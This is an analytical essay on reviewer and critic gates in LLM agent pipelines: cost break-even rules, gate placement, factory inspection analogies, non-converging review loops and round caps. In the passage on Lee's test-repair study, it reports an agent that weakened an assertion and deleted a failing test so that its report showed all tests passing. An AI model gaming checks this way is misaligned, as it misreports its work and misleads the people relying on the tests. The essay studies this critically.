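A second agent can also audit the review before anyone acts on it. In *Adversarial Review* (ICML 2026), a reviewer comments on the code and a critic challenges or revises the comments, for up to five rounds. The main agent edits the code only after they agree, and the new version goes through the same process. The code passes when both agree at the same time that it has no flaws.

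With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, a single call solved 77% of 105 programming-contest problems. Adding one reviewer left the rate at 77%, and with two independent reviewers it was 75%. The version with a critic solved 87%, about ten more problems than the single call. But the main agent could revise repeatedly in that version and revised only once in the reviewer versions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the critic and how much from the extra revisions.

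Agreement between the two agents was not always a good sign. *Adversarial Review* also scored the reviews on how closely they matched human comments on 100 real code changes. A reviewer paired with a critic scored 0.457, below a single reviewer's 0.495, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In one case, the critic found a real bug but withdrew the objection after the reviewer answered confidently without citing any code. In another, the critic endorsed the reviewer's doubtful comments and added a speculative one.

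The fix was again to require evidence. The revised prompt made the critic either agree, disagree and cite the code, or raise a concern that it could not support with a citation. If the critic raised an unsupported concern, the reviewer had to find code that confirmed its own comment or drop it. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of any version. Some of the gain may come from tuning to the 100 changes used for scoring, since the prompt was revised to address failures on those same changes.

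On 500 real software issues, adding a reviewer and a critic raised the share solved from 71.6% with a single call to 75.2%, or 18 more issues, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. In one case, the critic directed the main agent to the cause of a fault, while the single call had patched only a symptom. In another, the reviewer asked about a use that the issue never mentioned, and the critic did not dismiss the question. The main agent then added code for that use and failed tests that the single call's simpler patch had passed.

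Each of the 18 extra issues took as many tokens as about 97 ordinary runs. By comparison, about one in six second attempts succeeded in Huang's records. But the benchmark's tests had already identified the failures in those records, whereas the reviewer and critic had to find failures without the tests.

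## Where should gates stand, and how many are worth having?

Catching a defect saves the cost of the later stages that would have built on it. That cost varies by where the gate stands, so a reviewer worth paying for before one stage may be a waste of money before another.

### A break-even rule for one gate

Suppose a draft reaching a gate is defective with probability 1 − s. The gate catches a defect with probability 1 − e, and each catch saves later work worth L. A check costs K. The gate also rejects a sound draft with probability sβ, and redoing that draft costs R. The gate pays when

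(1 − s)(1 − e)L > K + sβR.

The worker has to repair a defect no matter when it is found, so L covers only the extra cost of finding it late, mostly from rerunning stages that built on it. If nobody would ever find the defect, L is the harm it does after delivery, minus the cost of repairing it now. The rule also assumes a rejection leads to a repair. If revision fixes only half of the caught defects, the saving halves, and any regressions reduce it further.

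For example, a gate might protect $3 of later work, catch 80% of defects and cost $0.25 per check. Suppose it also wrongly rejects 10% of sound drafts, at $1 each to redo. If 20% of drafts are defective, the average saving is 0.2 × 0.8 × $3 = $0.48 per draft. The cost is $0.25 for the check plus 0.8 × 0.1 × $1 = $0.08 for false rejections, so the gate saves a net 15 cents per draft. If only 5% are defective, the saving falls to $0.12 and the cost rises to about $0.35, so the gate loses about 22 cents per draft.

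Solving the rule for the defect rate gives the break-even point:

1 − s = (K + βR) / [(1 − e)L + βR].

In the example, the break-even defect rate is 0.35/2.5, or 14%. A cheaper and more accurate reviewer lowers it a lot. With the error rates Farrag measured on short functions and a price of 8.6 cents per review, it would be about 4%.

A terminating gate needs a higher defect rate to break even, because R is then the value of the lost task. If a finished task is worth $10, the gate in the example breaks even at a defect rate of 37%.

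### Which check comes first?

Deterministic checks are usually worth their cost even when defects are rare. In the example, a format check that costs a tenth of a cent, catches only 20% of defects and never rejects sound work would break even at a defect rate of about one in 600.

Running such a check first also saves money on later checks, because a draft that fails never reaches the reviewer. Suppose a test suite costs one cent per run and rejects 10% of drafts, while the reviewer in the example costs 25 cents and rejects 24%. If the two reject independently, checking a draft costs an average of 23.5 cents with the tests first and 25.8 cents with the reviewer first. In general, the check with the lowest cost per rejection should go first, and here that cost is 10 cents for the tests and $1.04 for the reviewer. The order would reverse if a test run cost more than about 10 cents, as a slow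 test on rented hardware might.

The first check also affects whether the second is worth having. If 20% of drafts are defective and the tests catch half of the defects, 10% are still defective after repair. This is below the reviewer's 14% break-even point, so a reviewer that would be worth having without the tests is not worth adding after them.

### Before the expensive step

The later work at risk, L, includes only work done before the next check that would catch the same defect. L is therefore largest just before a long stretch without checks or a stage that takes a lot of work.

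Suppose an agent writes a plan, a second agent spends $0.20 turning it into code, and the pipeline then runs a $2.80 simulation. Planning and coding each introduce a defect 10% of the time. A reviewer placed after the plan can keep the full $3 from being wasted, but it sees only planning defects, so it saves 24 cents per task and costs 34 cents. If the same reviewer is placed after the code, only the $2.80 for the simulation is still at stake, but the reviewer sees defects from both steps, nearly twice as many, so it saves about 43 cents per task and costs 33 cents.

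Some steps can't be undone, such as sending a payment or deleting a database. For these steps, L is the damage, which may be many times the cost of the pipeline. At a 1% defect rate, the gate in the example is worth adding if a mistake would cost more than about $44.

### How many reviewers?

Whether another gate is worth adding depends on the gates already there. In the example, a first reviewer reduces the defect rate from 20% to 4% if workers repair everything it catches. A second, equally good reviewer would then check work with a 4% defect rate, well below its break-even point. It would be worth adding only if more than 70% of the original drafts were defective.

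If the later work were worth $30 instead of $3, the break-even defect rate would fall to about 1.5%. A second reviewer would then be worth its cost, but a third would not, because the defect rate in the work reaching it would be only 0.8%. A tenfold increase in the value of the later work therefore justifies only one more reviewer. This calculation assumes that each reviewer catches 80% of the defects the others missed, which is optimistic for reviewers that run on the same model.

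### Inspection on production lines

Operations researchers have worked on this problem for factory inspection stations since the 1960s. *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* (Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2018) describes the same trade-off that Zhao and colleagues calculated for chains of model calls. Inspecting after every stage may cost more than it saves, while inspecting only at the end may mean repeating every stage.

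One of the oldest results is that partial inspection is rarely cheapest. *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (Lindsay and Bishop, 1964) showed that the total cost of inspection and scrap is lowest at an extreme point of the set of possible plans, which leaves relatively few plans to compare. In the simplest case, a station should inspect every item or none.

The break-even rule leads to the same conclusion. If a gate checks a randomly chosen share z of drafts, its expected net gain per draft is

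z[(1 − s)(1 − e)L − K − sβR].

The part in brackets doesn't depend on z, so if it is positive, the gain is greatest when z is 1, and if it is negative, the loss is smallest when z is 0. Checking half the drafts at random always gives a result between those at z = 0 and z = 1.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming derived a similar all-or-nothing criterion, which Papadakis (1985) tested against examples from manufacturing. The criterion assumes that the defect rate is stable and that a factory keeps out any batches made while the process was out of control. An agent pipeline can break this assumption when a provider updates the model or users start sending a new kind of task. Checking a sample can then be worthwhile because it reveals the change in the defect rate. The all-or-nothing result also applies only to drafts that look equally risky. If a pipeline has a way to identify the drafts that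 are more likely to be defective, it should check those and skip the rest.

Early models of inspection often assumed that inspectors made no errors. Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, found that known, constant error rates could significantly change the best number and placement of inspection stations, while erratic performance made little difference. The finding comes from simulated factories, but it suggests that designers should first measure an LLM reviewer's average error rates and worry less about how much its verdicts vary.

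### Where to set the threshold

A designer also has to decide how strict each gate should be. In *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, Chevalier and Wein (1997) studied strictness and placement together at a Hewlett-Packard plant where managers had a vague sense that they were testing too much. The plant tested the individual components on each assembled board, then the working board, then the finished product. The later tests found subtler faults, which took more effort to diagnose.

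Their model minimises the combined cost of testing, repairs and defects that reach customers. Under the best policy, a test rejects a board when

chance of a defect > (cost of repair) / (later cost of letting the defect through).

If a rejection costs $1 to deal with and a missed defect costs $4, the test should reject boards with more than a 25% chance of a defect. If a missed defect costs $20, the threshold falls to 5%. A reviewer that reports its confidence could use the same rule, with a lower rejection threshold before a costly step.

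Chevalier and Wein assigned a false alarm the same cost as a real repair, because engineers had to rule out every possible cause before concluding that a board was fine. A vague or mistaken critique can force a coding agent into a similar search.

They collected a lot of data but could not estimate everything the model needed, so they applied the model only in part. Their policy was still significantly better than the plant's existing one.

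Agent pipelines are short, so a program can calculate the expected cost of every possible gate placement. Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono (2011), in *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems*, note that the number of possible placements doubles with each workstation and passes two million at 21. A nine-stage pipeline has only 512. As at Hewlett-Packard, the hard part is measuring the defect rates and the costs.

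Without those measurements, designers rely on rules of thumb, which may be wrong. *Location of Quality Inspection Stations* (Peters and Williams, 1984) tested five such rules for production lines. For several of them, the condition that was supposed to justify the rule was not associated with how well it worked.

Checks in the middle of a process also help locate where a fault began. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) shows that the evidence a final result gives about an early step fades exponentially with the number of steps between them. A checkpoint resets this decay. If the evidence fades equally at every stage, evenly spaced checkpoints work best for diagnosing the hardest step. Otherwise, checkpoints should be closer together where the evidence fades fastest. A returning gate can send work back to the right stage only if the source of the fault is known.

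### How often to check during generation

Researchers have also studied this question within a single solution. A model can write several versions of the next step of a mathematics solution, have a second model, the verifier, score them, and continue from the best. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, varied the number of steps between calls to the verifier. During those steps, each surviving solution continued without branching.

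Checking every third step instead of every step raised the peak accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the strongest writer tested, by about four percentage points on a set of 500 problems. With checks at every third step, it reached about 88% using roughly a quarter of the computation it needed to reach 87.5% with checks at every step. Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker writer with no special training in mathematics, did best when every step was checked. This fits the break-even rule, since each check catches fewer mistakes when the writer makes fewer per step.

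Many of the checks were also redundant. More than half the time, the verifier's score changed by less than 1% of its range over two steps.

The savings came partly from writing less. If the model writes four versions of a step whenever it branches, branching at every step takes four written steps and four scores for each step of progress in a surviving solution. Branching at every third step takes two written steps and about 1.3 scores. Since less frequent checking also means less branching, the experiment can't separate their effects. The verifier also only chose between versions and never sent one back, so the results don't directly apply to a gate that returns work for revision.

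The effect of problem difficulty on the best interval is less clear. On harder competition problems, all of Chen and colleagues' model pairs tended to do better with less frequent checks when they had enough computation. Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026), in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, report the opposite, with step-by-step checks ahead on hard problems and a single final check ahead on easy ones. But their theorem predicts that step-by-step checks will win on easy problems too when the budget is large, which their own results contradict (87.4% against 89.7%). Chen and colleagues' results are the stronger evidence, though they come from small models that are now well behind the frontier.

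### Tests before coding, or review before merging?

The most direct evidence on where to check a whole team's work comes from MSEval, a benchmark in which agents build web applications from scratch. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of organising teams of agents, normally four to a team, on ten projects from university software courses, including a messaging app, an online shop and a live classroom. Each team had up to three rounds. After each round, an automated grader tried out the running application, scored it from 0 to 100 and reported any failures to the agents.

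DeepSeek v4 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro and GLM-5.2 completed all ten projects under all ten arrangements. The table averages results over these models and projects for the arrangements that differ most clearly in how they check work.

| Arrangement | Position of the check | Score after round 1 | Best score | Minutes to best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance tests first | Tests exist before the code | 53.8 | 83.3 | 142 |
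| Rotating roles | Testing role moves between agents | 48.1 | 83.3 | 145 |
| Manager oversight | Start and end of each round | 34.8 | 81.6 | 148 |
| Adversarial tester | Alongside building | 36.3 | 77.1 | 138 |
| Merge review | Before each change joins the shared code | 22.7 | 73.5 | 138 |

Writing the acceptance tests first tied with rotating roles for the highest average score of the ten arrangements, and merge review had the lowest. Acceptance tests scored higher than merge review on nine of the ten projects. The exception was a system for managing user permissions, where merge review scored 90.5 and acceptance tests scored 77.3.

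Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. Tests written at the start give every agent the same target, while a reviewer at merge has to reconcile changes that have already diverged. This is plausible, but the arrangements also differed in how many agents wrote code. Only two of the four agents on the merge-review team did, since the others were a reviewer and a maintainer. That alone could explain much of the low first-round score, especially since each round had a time limit. Acceptance tests may also have had an advantage because the agents wrote them from the same requirements the grader used.

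The paper's abstract states that "heavy managerial oversight degrades performance", but its results don't support this. The arrangement with a manager averaged 81.6, above the overall mean of 80.1 and less than two points below the best. It scored highest on two projects, the messaging app (83.7) and a marketplace for data labelling (80.9). Most combinations ran only once, so a two-point difference between averages could easily be chance.

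The evidence that merge review is slow is also mixed. On the messaging app, merge review took 282 minutes with Claude Opus 4.8 and 278 with GPT-5.5, while the other arrangements took between 74 and 192. But with DeepSeek v4 Flash, it was the fastest arrangement on the same project, at 62 minutes. Over all ten projects, it was slightly faster than average.

A quick test of login before other agents build on it protects far more work than the same test of a feature that nothing depends on. When login or friend requests didn't work, the grader could not test anything that relied on them. These knock-on failures made up 11% of all failed checks and occurred in 39% of runs. In one run, a single broken feature caused the grader to skip 14 later checks.

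After feedback, the score rose in 82% of the 600 steps from one round to the next, and 94.7% of runs ended with a higher score than they started with. An ordinary reviewer might achieve lower rates, because here the feedback came from the same grader that set the score.

The remaining 18% of steps brought no improvement, and some did damage. In one run with a manager, a third-round repair fixed profile editing and the documentation but broke user search, message sending and several group features, and the score fell from 80.9 to 66.0. If its scores are reliable, a pipeline can limit this damage by keeping the best version so far and returning to it when a revision scores lower.

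### Matching the reviewers to the risk

A pipeline that can estimate how risky a change is can vary the review it gives each change. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that does this for the company's own code. Up to seven specialised reviewers examine a proposed change in parallel for problems in areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating agent then removes duplicate findings, drops doubtful ones and decides whether to approve the change.

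A program sorts the changes before any model runs:

| Level | Changes it covers | Agents | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 lines | 2 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 lines | 4 | $0.67 |
| Full | Over 100 lines, or many files | 7 or more | $1.68 |

Even a one-line change to a security-sensitive file gets the full review. In terms of the break-even rule, line count is a rough measure of the chance of a defect, and the security exception covers changes where a missed defect would do the most harm.

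Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes. The average review cost $1.19, for a total of about $156,000, and the median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds. If every review had cost as much as a full one, the total would have been about 41% higher. Using three levels of review saved less than that difference, because a full review of a small change would cost less than the average full review.

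About 52% of the cost went to the strongest models, which only the coordinator uses, so the company spent about as much on judging the reviewers' findings as on producing them. This judging is part of the cost of running many reviewers in parallel, though it may also prevent false rejections.

Cloudflare deliberately made this gate lenient. A critical finding blocks a change, but a single warning doesn't. If an engineer comments "break glass", the system approves the change whatever the reviewers found. Engineers did this 288 times, for 0.6% of changes. The low figure suggests wrongful blocks were rarely serious enough to override. It isn't a false-rejection rate, though, because engineers can also dispute a finding or make the requested change.

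The reviewers reported about 7,400 critical problems, at a cost of roughly $21 each. If most were real, the system almost certainly paid for itself, since one production failure can cost far more. But Cloudflare doesn't report how many findings were correct, and the total may count some problems more than once because the system repeats unfixed findings at each new review. Without a comparison to a single reviewer, we also can't tell how many of the seven were worth having.

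### Merging several reviewers into one call

Parallel reviewers all need the same background. Cloudflare keeps it in a shared file because copying it into seven prompts would use seven times as many tokens for it. A pipeline could go further and merge several agents into a single call, in which the model reads the background once and answers in every role. *Agent Capsules* (Ray, 2026) presents a system that determines when merging is safe.

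The system starts with one call per agent and uses the agents' behaviour to estimate whether merging the calls is likely to save much. Before switching, it tries the merged version and has a stronger model score the output from 0 to 1. If the average score over recent runs falls below a set floor, the system returns to separate calls or moves to a less aggressive form of merging. In the first such form, each agent uses its tools in a separate call, and only the final reasoning is merged. In the next, every agent has its own call again but receives earlier agents' output.

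Merging can be especially harmful to reviewers. In Ray's code-review pipeline, each reviewing agent normally made about eight tool calls to examine the code. In a merged call, the agents could not use their tools and wrote incoherent reviews of code they had never read. The average score in this condition was 0.313. When the system could move to the less aggressive forms, the score rose to 0.724, just below the floor of 0.75, and token use fell by 10%. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because by Ray's count only one of the seven runs in the low-scoring condition used merging.

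Adding more background to a merged call didn't reliably help. When agents wrote out their reasoning before the call, one group's analysis improved but another group's research got worse. Ray concludes that merged calls compress their answers, and that more material gives them more to compress.

Much of the saving didn't require merging agents. In a 14-agent pipeline for researching competitors, the system still made one call per agent but used 51% fewer input tokens than a hand-built version in LangGraph, a popular agent framework, partly because each agent received only the output it had declared it needed. A designer with several reviewers could therefore start by trimming what each one reads, and consider merging only those that can judge the work from the text in the prompt.

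## Why do some reviewer loops never converge?

A reviewer loop ends in approval only when the list of open findings is empty, or at least contains nothing serious enough to block the work. In each round, the worker resolves some findings and the reviewer adds others. A simple model shows where the two balance. Suppose each round resolves a share s of the open findings and then adds n new ones. If x findings are open after one review, the number open after the next is

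(1 − s)x + n.

The list stops changing when the worker resolves as many findings as the reviewer adds, so it settles at

n/s

instead of zero. With s = 0.8 and n = 2, it settles at 2.5. A list of ten findings would fall to 4, then 2.8, then 2.56, and after that it would barely move.

Improving the worker alone can't solve this, because each review would still add two new findings even if every revision resolved all the earlier ones. The loop converges only if reviews eventually stop producing new findings.

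In practice, the number of new findings varies from round to round, so a review will sometimes find nothing by chance. If new findings arrive independently at an average of two per round, about one review in seven finds nothing. A loop that stops at the first empty review would then finish after about seven rounds on average, but one more review would have an 86% chance of finding something new.

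### When the findings do run out

In two published cases, the list of defects did reach zero. Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, used Claude agents to check about 7,150 lines of instructions for a seven-agent pipeline, and corrected the defects after each round. The nine rounds found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. The count sometimes rose because correcting one file could make it inconsistent with another, and because later rounds checked more of the connections between files.

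A reviewer loop can look stalled for a long time and still converge. In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026), an agent changed 189 files of a large program and then repeatedly checked the code against a written specification. Each of the first 15 rounds led to between 2 and 21 corrections, including ten in the fifteenth, and the next two led to none. A cap of five rounds would have left 62 of the 116 corrections undone. The project took three days and cost $2,430.

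The specification probably helped because Abenhaïm froze it before coding began. Unlike an instruction to look for problems, a fixed specification contains a limited number of requirements, so the mismatches can run out as long as repairs don't keep creating more.

Both cases come from people who checked their own systems. A clean round means only that the reviewer found nothing, and Calboreanu's auditors came from the same model family as the agents that wrote the instructions, so they may have missed the same kinds of errors. Calboreanu stopped after one clean round but recommends that others wait for two in a row, which Abenhaïm did.

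### A criterion the worker can't meet

The open-findings model assumes that the worker can eventually resolve every finding. Any that it can't resolve stay on the list. With n = 2 and one in ten new findings impossible to resolve, the list gains a permanent entry every five rounds on average. One permanent entry is enough to prevent approval if it blocks the work. This may be why the Tang pipeline got stuck on Kimi.

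A reviewer loop can stall because the worker fails to make full use of accurate feedback. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), researchers at Johns Hopkins University had models answer questions repeatedly, with feedback from GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answers. Accuracy improved but levelled off below what the models could have reached by using all the feedback. Making the answers more random and ruling out earlier wrong answers both helped, but neither raised accuracy to that level. Current models may do better.

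### Agreement on the fault but not the remedy

A loop can also stall when a worker faces demands that are each reasonable but that no single revision can satisfy. *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree*, a 2026 account from the security vendor Contrast Security, describes one such loop.

The task was to make changing the email address on a user account safer. The user had to confirm a password, and the application would then send a token to the existing address. The email would change only after the user presented the token. A coding agent built this correctly but left in place an older function that updated any part of the user record immediately, so a request to that function could change the email without any confirmation.

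In the first review, the security reviewer reported the bypass as a single blocking finding. The coding agent responded by making the old function return an error for any request that contained an email address. This broke parts of the application that sent back the whole user record, including the email, during ordinary updates.

The agent repaired that damage in the second round, but the reviewers flagged the bypass again. Four of them raised it this time, and there were seven blocking findings. The third round did not resolve it either. The pipeline reached its round limit after about half an hour, with the original fault still present and 37 findings, 7 of them blocking.

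The reviewers agreed on the fault but asked for different fixes. One asked the function to "reject" email changes, which would return an error. Another asked it to "strip" the email from the request and process the rest. A third asked it to "ignore" the email, which would process the request without saving the new address. The coding agent received these instructions as separate items in a flat list and could not satisfy all of them in one revision.

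Stripping and ignoring have the same result for whoever sends the request, so the choice was between returning an error and leaving the address unchanged. The first revision had already shown that returning an error every time broke existing features. But a flat list doesn't show the worker that three of its items are competing answers to one question.

Contrast Security also suggests that the loop may have stalled because the fix required two functions to behave consistently while the agent revised one file at a time. One run is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The increase from one blocking finding to seven also exaggerates how much the code deteriorated, since several reviewers reported the same fault. The company says most of its runs converge, so this case shows how a loop can stall but not how often.

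### Repairs that break something else

The error response in that run closed one problem and opened another, much as a third-round repair did in one of the MSEval runs. The open-findings model can include this effect. Suppose each resolved finding creates r new ones on average, and m new findings per round come from other causes. The list then settles at

m / [s(1 − r)].

With s = 0.8 and m = 2, an r of 0.5 doubles the settling point from 2.5 to 5. If r is 1 or more, the list never settles. But if m is zero and r is below 1, the list shrinks to nothing, though more slowly. So occasional damage from repairs isn't enough by itself to stall a loop, which is consistent with the uneven decline in Calboreanu's counts.

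*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) measured how often repairs undo earlier progress. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, both now far behind the frontier, wrote configurations for cloud services. A program tested each configuration against security rules and returned the failures to the model, for up to five rounds of repair.

In 24.8% of revisions, the changes broke at least one rule that had passed before. That figure is probably too high, because it counts a rule as broken even if the rule failed for one storage bucket and still passed for another. When Agyekum and Santos counted only rules that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere, the rate fell to 5.2%, though this stricter count misses real damage that affects only some resources. Revisions that broke a rule changed 2.6 times as much code as the others, and most of the damage came from restructuring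 the configuration. By the looser count, 36.6% of broken rules passed again later in the same run, after an average of 1.2 rounds.

Without tests, repairs can do much more damage. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) asked small language models to repeatedly find and fix bugs in short C++ programs, with no test results or record of earlier rounds. In one set of runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started with working programs and fixed one supposed bug at a time. Its revisions broke a working program 29% of the time and repaired a broken one only 6% of the time. Repeated revision at those rates would leave about 17% of programs working, by the earlier formula q/(q + d).

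Rewriting the whole file did less damage. In runs that started with broken programs, whole-file repairs succeeded slightly more often than they did harm (10% versus 7%). Stronger models would presumably do much better.

### Failures that don't identify their cause

A worker also needs to know what to repair. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, Lee (2026) studied agents that write and repair automated tests for a large web application. One agent chooses a feature, another plans a test and a third writes it. A program then runs the test in a browser, and a self-correction agent revises it if it fails. Over 126 days, the system produced 300 reports on ten groups of related tests. Seven groups converged after an average of 3.4 repairs, and three did not converge.

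The 30% failure rate is weak evidence about repair loops in general. Two of the three families have no recorded retries, and one of these came from an early run that nobody repeated. The third family produced 113 consecutive failure reports. In each, the planner proposed a plausible test, but the system could not extract any code from the coder's reply, so no test ran. The pipeline kept retrying, to a depth of 16, even though its repair process needed a test to fix. A check that the reply contained code would have caught the problem before the first repair attempt.

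Lee attributes the stalled repairs mainly to a missing correctness signal. The self-correction agent could rerun a revised test, but the result could not show whether the test was right. A browser test may fail because it looks for the wrong button, the application has a bug, or a page loads too slowly. Navigation or environment timeouts appeared in 40% of the reports. If a slow page caused the failure, rewriting the test's instructions won't help, and if the test then passes by chance, the useless change may look like a repair.

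A pass can also be misleading. In one family, the agent replaced a check that a value equalled 5 with one that accepted almost any value. In another, it deleted a test that kept failing, and the final report showed that all the remaining tests had passed. Excluding these two families, five properly converged, not seven. The missing signal can keep a loop running indefinitely or let it finish with the fault still there.

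The agents in Park and Chung (2026), *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework*, get better feedback. They write simulations that find where to put material in a structure, for example to make a beam as stiff as possible with half the material. A coder agent writes the script, an ordinary program runs it, and a reviewer agent uses any error message to suggest a correction.

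In one case, the reviewer's correction introduced a new error. The next run exposed it, and the coder fixed it in the following round. One error message from this exchange included the name of the failed function and the mismatched sizes of two arrays, which gave the agents a specific fault to repair. Running the code tested the reviewer's bad advice immediately, so it did not stall the loop.

Running the code exposes only some kinds of faults. In one case, the user asked to limit the amount of material in a structure, but the script limited the stress instead. The script ran without errors, and a separate critic found the mistake by comparing the result with the request. On the hardest of three design problems, the system needed 2 to 12 retries and succeeded in eight of ten trials, so execution feedback allowed it to recover often but not always.

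### A reviewer that always finds more

Some new findings come from reviewing again. *More Rounds, More Noise* isolates this effect by keeping the work unchanged between rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code and text, each with five planted errors. It then asked questions, received answers from a separate session, and reviewed the same piece again.

The extra round increased false findings by 62% over a single review, from 5.2 to 8.5 per piece. It found an average of only 0.37 more real errors per piece, and in half of the pieces it found none. The paper attributes this to "false positive pressure". The first review has usually found the easier errors, so a reviewer that still has to produce findings reports speculative ones.

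If every later round of a reviewer loop added as many findings, n would be about 3.6. With s = 0.8, the list would settle at 4.5 findings even if no repair broke anything. Real loops may behave differently, because the reviewer sees revised work and may be told to approve it when nothing serious remains.

A reviewer can also start criticising the answers to its questions instead of the work. In one case from the pilot experiment, three of four new findings were about those answers. A revised prompt that told reviewers to concentrate on the work only reduced the average number of false findings from 11.4 to 10.5. A loop that passes the worker's explanations back to the reviewer could have the same problem, since every reply gives the reviewer more to criticise.

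Other findings are reasonable suggestions that the reviewer treats as defects. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 2,269 real code changes that had gone through two to ten rounds of review. Optional improvements and speculative concerns made up 27.8% of the models' false findings. If the worker carries out every suggestion, the program grows and the reviewer has more to examine in the next round.

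A user of the coding platform Replit described a similar case in an undated forum post, *Agent is battling until eternity with the 'code reviewer'*. The agent kept adding unnecessary features to a simple app during its exchanges with the reviewer until the user stopped it. This anecdote can't establish the cause or how common the problem is.

Making a reviewer less critical can end the loop without improving its judgement. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a pattern in the internal activity of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that affected how readily it edited code. When they suppressed this pattern, the model stopped editing, so it left every working program intact but repaired none of the broken ones.

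### Losing track of earlier decisions

A reviewer that loses track of earlier fixes can reopen settled questions. In *From Static to Dynamic*, fixed defects that the models reported as new made up the largest group of false findings, at 32.5%. Even when a model correctly identified a defect, it often misjudged whether the defect was new, still open or resolved. Claude Haiku 4.5 got this status right about 80% of the time, and Qwen3 Max only 44%. The most common status error was labelling a resolved defect as new, which accounted for 38.3% of them.

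Each of these mistakes gives the worker a finding with nothing left to fix. Forgetting can also let the loop end with a defect still in the work, because the defect drops off the list without being repaired. Of the defects the models missed, 25.1% were ones they had stopped tracking before anyone resolved them. The benchmark used records of past reviews, so it doesn't show how often these errors would stall a live loop.

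A worker with no record of earlier rounds can undo its own changes. In the experiment by Wang-Lin and colleagues, each new version of a program depended only on the current one. With randomness turned off, the same version always led to the same edit, so once an old version reappeared, the loop would repeat the same edits forever. The models often entered such cycles, adding a change and later removing it. Some cycles alternated between a working program and a broken one.

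Cycles were more common when the model fixed one bug at a time than when it rewrote the whole file. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a full rewrite makes it easier to keep the program's logic consistent, while a small edit may require another edit elsewhere. Adding randomness prevents a loop from locking into an exact cycle, but the worker still has no record of why it rejected an earlier version. In their experiments, when randomness was on and the model made small edits, it still broke working programs more often than it repaired broken ones.

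### How common are repetition and missed stopping points?

MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of multi-agent system failures from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, includes two categories that often appear in stalled loops: repeating earlier steps without progress and failing to recognise that the task is complete. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to agents running on models that included GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3 Flash, and reports repeated steps at 15.7% and missed stopping conditions at 12.4%. These are probably shares of all the failures found rather than of runs, since repetition occurred in more than half of the Gemini runs.

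Repeated steps were the most common failure for every model, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. But repetition was no more common in failed runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. An agent may have good reason to rerun a test after changing the code, so a repeated step doesn't by itself show that a loop has stalled.

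## What guarantees that a loop stops, and how often is the guarantee missing?

A reviewer loop that never converges will still end if ordinary code counts the rounds and stops at a fixed number. That number is a bound because it applies whatever the worker and the reviewer write. "Revise until the reviewer approves" is only an exit condition. It defines when the loop may end, but the loop can run indefinitely if a model's output decides whether to continue.

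### When a model decides whether to continue

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the open-source project bisheng. A function calls a model and checks why the model stopped writing. If the model requested a web search, the function adds the request and a reply to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model makes no search request. The code doesn't limit the number of calls, and each call sends a longer conversation than the last.

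Most runs of such a loop probably end quickly. If the model has at least a 20% chance of stopping on each call, the loop takes at most five calls on average, and at most about 1% of runs are still going after 20. But the number of calls has no maximum, and the 20% is an assumption. A model may become less likely to stop as its conversation fills up with failed searches.

*Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) proves a more general version of this result. It gives every state of a task a rank, a whole number that reaches zero when the task is done. If the agents have at least a probability ε of lowering the rank at every step, and no other move raises it, the expected number of steps is at most the starting rank divided by ε. With five open findings and ε = 0.25, the bound is 20 steps.

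Reviewer loops often break the condition that the rank never rises, because a new review can add findings. Even when the condition holds, the result limits the average length of a run, not the maximum.

A cap on the number of rounds guarantees that a loop stops, however the agents behave. In the loop described in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026), the critic's stage adds one to a counter each round, and the loop stops when the counter reaches its maximum, regardless of the other stopping signals. The three-line proof covers any sequence of drafts, including one designed to keep the loop going. The paper dropped an earlier claim that successive drafts must get closer together, and now claims only that the loop ends.

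### Limits that don't cover the cycle

The popular agent frameworks all provide some way to limit a loop. LangChain and CrewAI cap the number of iterations, the OpenAI Agents SDK caps the number of turns, LangGraph has a recursion limit, and AutoGen has termination conditions. LangChain's documentation warns that turning its limit off may cause an infinite loop. A developer can still leave a limit out, disable it, or put it where it doesn't cover the loop.

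A cap on an agent's turns doesn't guarantee that a review loop stops if the count resets with each revision. Suppose a coding agent may take up to 20 turns per revision, and a reviewer can reject the code any number of times. After ten rejections, the coder has worked on 11 versions and may have taken 220 turns without exceeding its cap.

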